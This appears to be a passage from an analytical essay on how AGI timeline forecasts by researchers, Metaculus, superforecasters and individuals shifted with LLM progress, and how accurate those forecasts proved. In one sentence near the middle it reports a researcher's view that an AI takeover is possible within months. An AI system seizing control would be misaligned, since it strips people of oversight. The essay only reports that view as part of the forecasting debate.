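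Crowding out also requires the number of people working on alternatives to fall, and in a growing field that number can rise even as their share shrinks. If the field quadruples while the share working on other methods drops from 40 to 20 per cent, the number of people working on them doubles; it halves if the share drops to 5 per cent. Chollet's claim that nearly everyone works on LLMs is about the share, so it does not show whether fewer people now work on alternatives.

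Investors are still funding work on the missing technologies. LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds world models and raised about $1 billion in early 2026. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns by trial and error instead of from human text, and it raised a similar amount that spring. The two sums together are roughly 0.5% of what the five largest US technology firms spent on capital projects in 2025. But an early idea needs much less money than a data centre, and few researchers with an unfashionable method have ever had a billion dollars to test it.

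Funding for a research approach does not show that it works. Wang, LeCun and their colleagues developed a method that lets a world model adapt while it plans. This addresses one of the abilities LLMs lack, but it does not show that a world model can do a desk job. Weak early results would not be strong evidence against world models either, since rivals to an established method often start out worse than it.

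People who develop alternatives can also use LLMs to write their code, so LLMs may delay these alternatives at first and speed them up later. Suppose LLMs have already delayed a rival method by five years, the low end of Chollet's estimate, but now double the speed of the remaining work. The method still arrives earlier than it would have without LLMs if more than ten years of work remained at the old pace. If LLMs speed up the work by only 25 per cent, that threshold rises to 25 years. Chollet is therefore most likely to be right about a delay if the method was already close or its inventors gain little from writing code faster.

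## How forecasters changed their dates as language models improved

The four premises support only a small change in long-term forecasts. Most people who publish AGI forecasts have changed theirs by more, some by decades and others by a few years, and several later reversed part of the change. Their record shows which evidence persuaded them and how well they have predicted AI so far, but it cannot show whether the premises are true, because forecasters can all be wrong.

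### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again in October 2023. In the first survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In the second, they gave it the same chance by 2047. The corresponding date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved only one year earlier, and the date for full automation had moved 28 years later.

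Differences between the two samples do not explain the shift. In 2022 Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 they added four more venues and received 2,778 responses, but participants from the original two conferences answered very similarly to the full sample. Response rates were low, at 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. Few respondents (7.6 per cent) said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so the survey did not mainly attract enthusiasts. However, many people were probably giving a quick answer to a question they had rarely considered.

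The wording of the question affects the dates more than it affects the change between surveys. Even with the wording that produced later dates, respondents in 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence in 34 years, less than the 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022. Both surveys used both wordings, so the fall is real, even if neither the 2022 date (2060) nor the 2023 date (2047) is very reliable.

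The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation from 142 years to 93, a drop of about 35 per cent in each case. In the earlier example, finishing one of three equally hard parts shortened the wait by only 11 per cent, so the researchers did more than count language as finished. They answered as if AI as a whole were advancing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought. They even brought forward the dates at which machines could replace truck drivers and surgeons, whose work ChatGPT cannot do. Their answers contradict the third premise, though most of the researchers had probably never considered it.

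### Metaculus and the robot test

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from volunteers. Its main AGI question requires a single system to answer exam questions, solve programming problems, use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to tell whether it is a machine. An easier question, about "weakly general" AI, has no robotics test.

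In 2020 the forecast for the main Metaculus question was about 2070. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) puts it at 2040 on 31 October 2022. Grace and colleagues give later medians of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By early 2026 the date had moved later, to July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). About 30 of the 37 years between the 2070 and 2033 forecasts were lost before ChatGPT was released.

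The median forecast for the easier question was 2028 in October 2022 and February 2028 in early 2026. It barely changed during three years of rapid progress in LLMs, presumably because forecasters had already expected something like that progress. Over the same period, the median for the main question moved seven years earlier, which shrank the gap between the two from 12 years to five. So forecasters mostly changed their minds about the main question's extra requirements, including the robot. That question also has a tougher conversation test, so robotics may explain only part of the change. Different people take part each year, so the median can move without anyone changing their mind.

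### Superforecasters and expert panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. Participants forecast when "advanced AI" would arrive. To count, a system had to pass tests like those on Metaculus, except that it had to learn an old video game quickly instead of building a model car. The median superforecaster said 2060, and the median expert said 2046.

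In their written reasons, the teams discussed a version of the argument for a small update. Those who favoured later dates thought that AI might stop improving with scale and that researchers would then need new breakthroughs. Those who favoured earlier dates pointed to impressive recent progress, and their opponents replied that this gave the recent past too much weight. Forecasters were therefore already citing missing technologies as a reason for later dates before ChatGPT appeared.

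The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by spring 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2047 for AGI and the experts gave 2050. Both dates are conditional on agreement before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups considered 80 per cent likely.

| Group and event | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | | |
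| AI researchers: full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 | | |
| Metaculus: main AGI question, with robot | 2040 | 2039 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Metaculus: "weakly general" AI | 2028 | | | 2028 |
| Superforecasters: "advanced AI", then LEAP's AGI | 2060 | | | 2047 |
| Experts: "advanced AI", then LEAP's AGI | 2046 | | | 2050 |

The event in the last row became harder to achieve, so the experts may also have moved their forecasts earlier, even though they seem to have become more cautious. A system could pass the tests for advanced AI and still fall well short of LEAP's AGI, which has to outperform top professionals at nearly all desk work.

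Superforecasters came to expect AGI much sooner. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13 per cent chance that cheap AI would be able to replace human labour fully, or transform the world as much, by 2070. LEAP's figures for 2026 imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2047. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows a higher price, and the two panels are not identical, but these differences are unlikely to explain a chance three times as high by a date 23 years earlier.

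### Individual forecasters and their reasons

Individual forecasters often explain why they changed their dates, which a group's median does not show. Matthew Barnett, who had offered bets against early AGI in 2022, revised his forecast after ChatGPT came out. *Updating my AI timelines* gives his median as 2047 for transformative AI, meaning economic growth above 30 per cent a year or something as important. He had expected LLMs to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the answer. Using ChatGPT convinced him that this was a much weaker barrier than he had thought, though he attributed the change to his own earlier ignorance and not to any new ability in the model.

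Barnett had other reasons too. He expected companies to spend more on training than he had thought, and AI to speed up its own development. He also cut his estimate of the delay from regulation from 20 years to between three and ten. Finally, almost everyone else had moved their dates earlier, and he thought this justified a substantial change even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. This last reason risks counting the same evidence twice, if Barnett moves partly because others did and others then treat his change as independent.

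In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, which gave a median date of 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* explains that deep learning had continued to improve with scale and that training on short tasks might be enough. Part of the change also came from Cotra lowering the bar for what people would have to build first to AI that automates AI research, which would speed up later progress.

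In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts later, as Greenblatt did after GPT-5. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, so he shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, he also decided that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if the doubling time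 stays at four months. Roughly a third of the move may therefore reflect a different view of what an Automated Coder requires.

A larger revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

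Their reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. This is evidence against the fourth premise, that LLMs do little to bring the missing technologies closer, but it does not show that anyone has solved continual learning. The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on how much of the acceleration came from AI. If AI accounted for less than half, as Tadepalli estimates, the same calculation gives a factor below 1.4.

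Others also reacted to the METR estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Less than a year earlier, Patel had argued that firms made little use of AI because models lacked necessary abilities. Mowshowitz also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, but he notes that many people remain sceptical.

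The co-founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI soon too. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*, that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". Hassabis counts a system as AGI only if it has the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In November, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg sees a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028. Minimal AGI means an AI that can do the mental tasks ordinary people can do, which is a much lower bar than Hassabis's.

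Legg's forecast is unusual because its date has hardly changed. In 2011, years before the first LLMs, he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. LLM progress has since made him more confident.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but many people who made one also predicted results that are now known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 2025 results with the forecasts of 421 people. This group was optimistic about the speed of AI progress, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

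| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
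| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, except for hacking. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue, which was almost twice as high as they expected, and overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem. They expected 2 per cent to do so, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

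Forecasters with less interest in early AGI made larger mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave probabilities of 21 to 44 per cent to benchmark results that AI achieved by mid-2025, and superforecasters gave 7 to 20 per cent. LEAP's panel made a similar mistake in 2026 when it forecast the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

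Forecasters missed by the most in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, a newer wave of the survey by Grace and colleagues. The median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* came closer, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd, who expected fast progress, had put the chance at only 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

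Some forecasters overestimated AI. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that checks public predictions, found that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 were too optimistic. The series uses a convenience sample, and people who make bold public claims may be more optimistic than people who answer surveys. Todd found milder overoptimism among the heads of AI companies, whose predictions for the next six months usually took six to 18 months to come true. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

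### Whether a missed benchmark should change the date of AGI

A benchmark result should change a forecast of AGI's date only to the extent that the result was more likely under one view of the date than another. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore close to 1, and the results give neither group much reason to change its date.

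The 2022 tournament gives a stronger reason to change the forecast. The experts assigned roughly two to three times as much probability as the superforecasters did to the results that occurred. At a ratio of 2.5, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should now give the experts 71 per cent of the weight. If the combined forecast is a weighted average of the two groups' medians for advanced AI, 2046 and 2060, it moves only three years, from 2053 to 2050, despite the superforecasters' serious mistake. This calculation treats all the benchmarks as one observation, because the same models did well on most of them. It also generously assumes that people who forecast benchmarks well forecast AGI well, which the 2025 survey gives some reason to doubt.

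Some forecasting mistakes are only about how benchmarks behave. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can take as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. Correcting this improved his later benchmark forecasts but gave no reason to expect AGI sooner. He had also assumed that the faster progress after 2024 might slow towards the older trend. This second mistake matters more for AGI forecasts, at least for people who base their dates on the trend.

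The mathematical results are harder to dismiss because researchers had expected them so late. In 2023, researchers thought AI would write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem. The newer survey's date of 2054 is also seven years later than the 2047 that researchers gave in 2023 for machines that can do every task. The two dates come from different surveys, but they cannot both be right if every task includes mathematics. They suggest that many researchers considered long-standing mathematical problems among the last things AI would solve.

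Anyone who believed this should now expect AGI much sooner under the latest-date rule. They could instead conclude, as Benson-Tilsen does, that the problems needed less general intelligence than they had thought. In that case, they should say which other requirement they now expect to be met last, and why they had not already given it a later date.

Progress on tests may also matter less than progress in ordinary work. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people who forecast early dates for AGI predict, but more useful only as fast as those who forecast late dates predict. But revenue grew faster than even the optimistic forecasters expected. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, while LEAP's superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. High revenue shows that customers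 value what models can already do, but it is weaker evidence that models will soon learn on the job or work without supervision.

### Why forecasters still disagree

The same people's forecasts can differ by decades depending on how AGI is defined. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75 per cent chance by 2100. If the probability rises steadily between those years, it reaches about 42 per cent by 2070. In the survey that followed, many of the same people gave AGI only a 13 per cent chance by 2070. Individual answers were inconsistent too. About 26 per cent of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arising by 2070, but 38 per cent agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

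Definitions explain less of the 17-year gap between Metaculus's 2033 and the LEAP experts' 2050. Metaculus's definition requires a robot and LEAP's does not, which should make the Metaculus date later. But LEAP's definition covers nearly every task in every desk job, and its question asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, both of which should make the LEAP date later. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it is really AGI, should answer 2050. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) makes a similar criticism of another LEAP question, which asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario for 2030. The institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario.

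Reluctance to follow a trend to its conclusion also seems to play a part. The median LEAP expert's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implied that task length would double about every seven months. But the experts' median date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks implied that each doubling after 2026 would take two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implied a milder slowdown. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, and there are reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the limits on spending that Todd described in 2025. But the slowdown the experts' dates imply is so sudden that it looks more like reluctance to extend the trend.

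LEAP also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while 74 per cent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. This stability is weaker evidence of inertia, because one level is a very large difference.

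People who take full account of the evidence should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their probability of AGI by a given year. The long fall in the Metaculus date from 2020 to 2025 therefore suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly, although several real surprises in a row could produce the same pattern. The move to a later date in early 2026 and the AI Futures Project's changes in both directions are more consistent with taking full account of the evidence.

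Beliefs about missing technologies probably explain most of the remaining disagreement among well-informed people. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, even when they share a definition of AGI. For example, when Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, publicly argued that it was decades away. According to Epoch AI, they disagreed mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, not about how fast scores would rise. Higher scores alone would therefore do little to reduce their disagreement.

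Forecasters can agree on a date but disagree about the reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists who broadly agreed on AI's effects gave very different reasons. Some thought high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble. Others expected better agents to bring companies far more revenue without more staff. A model that learned reliably on the job would probably make the two groups' views diverge, because it would remove one group's main doubt and confirm what the other already expected.
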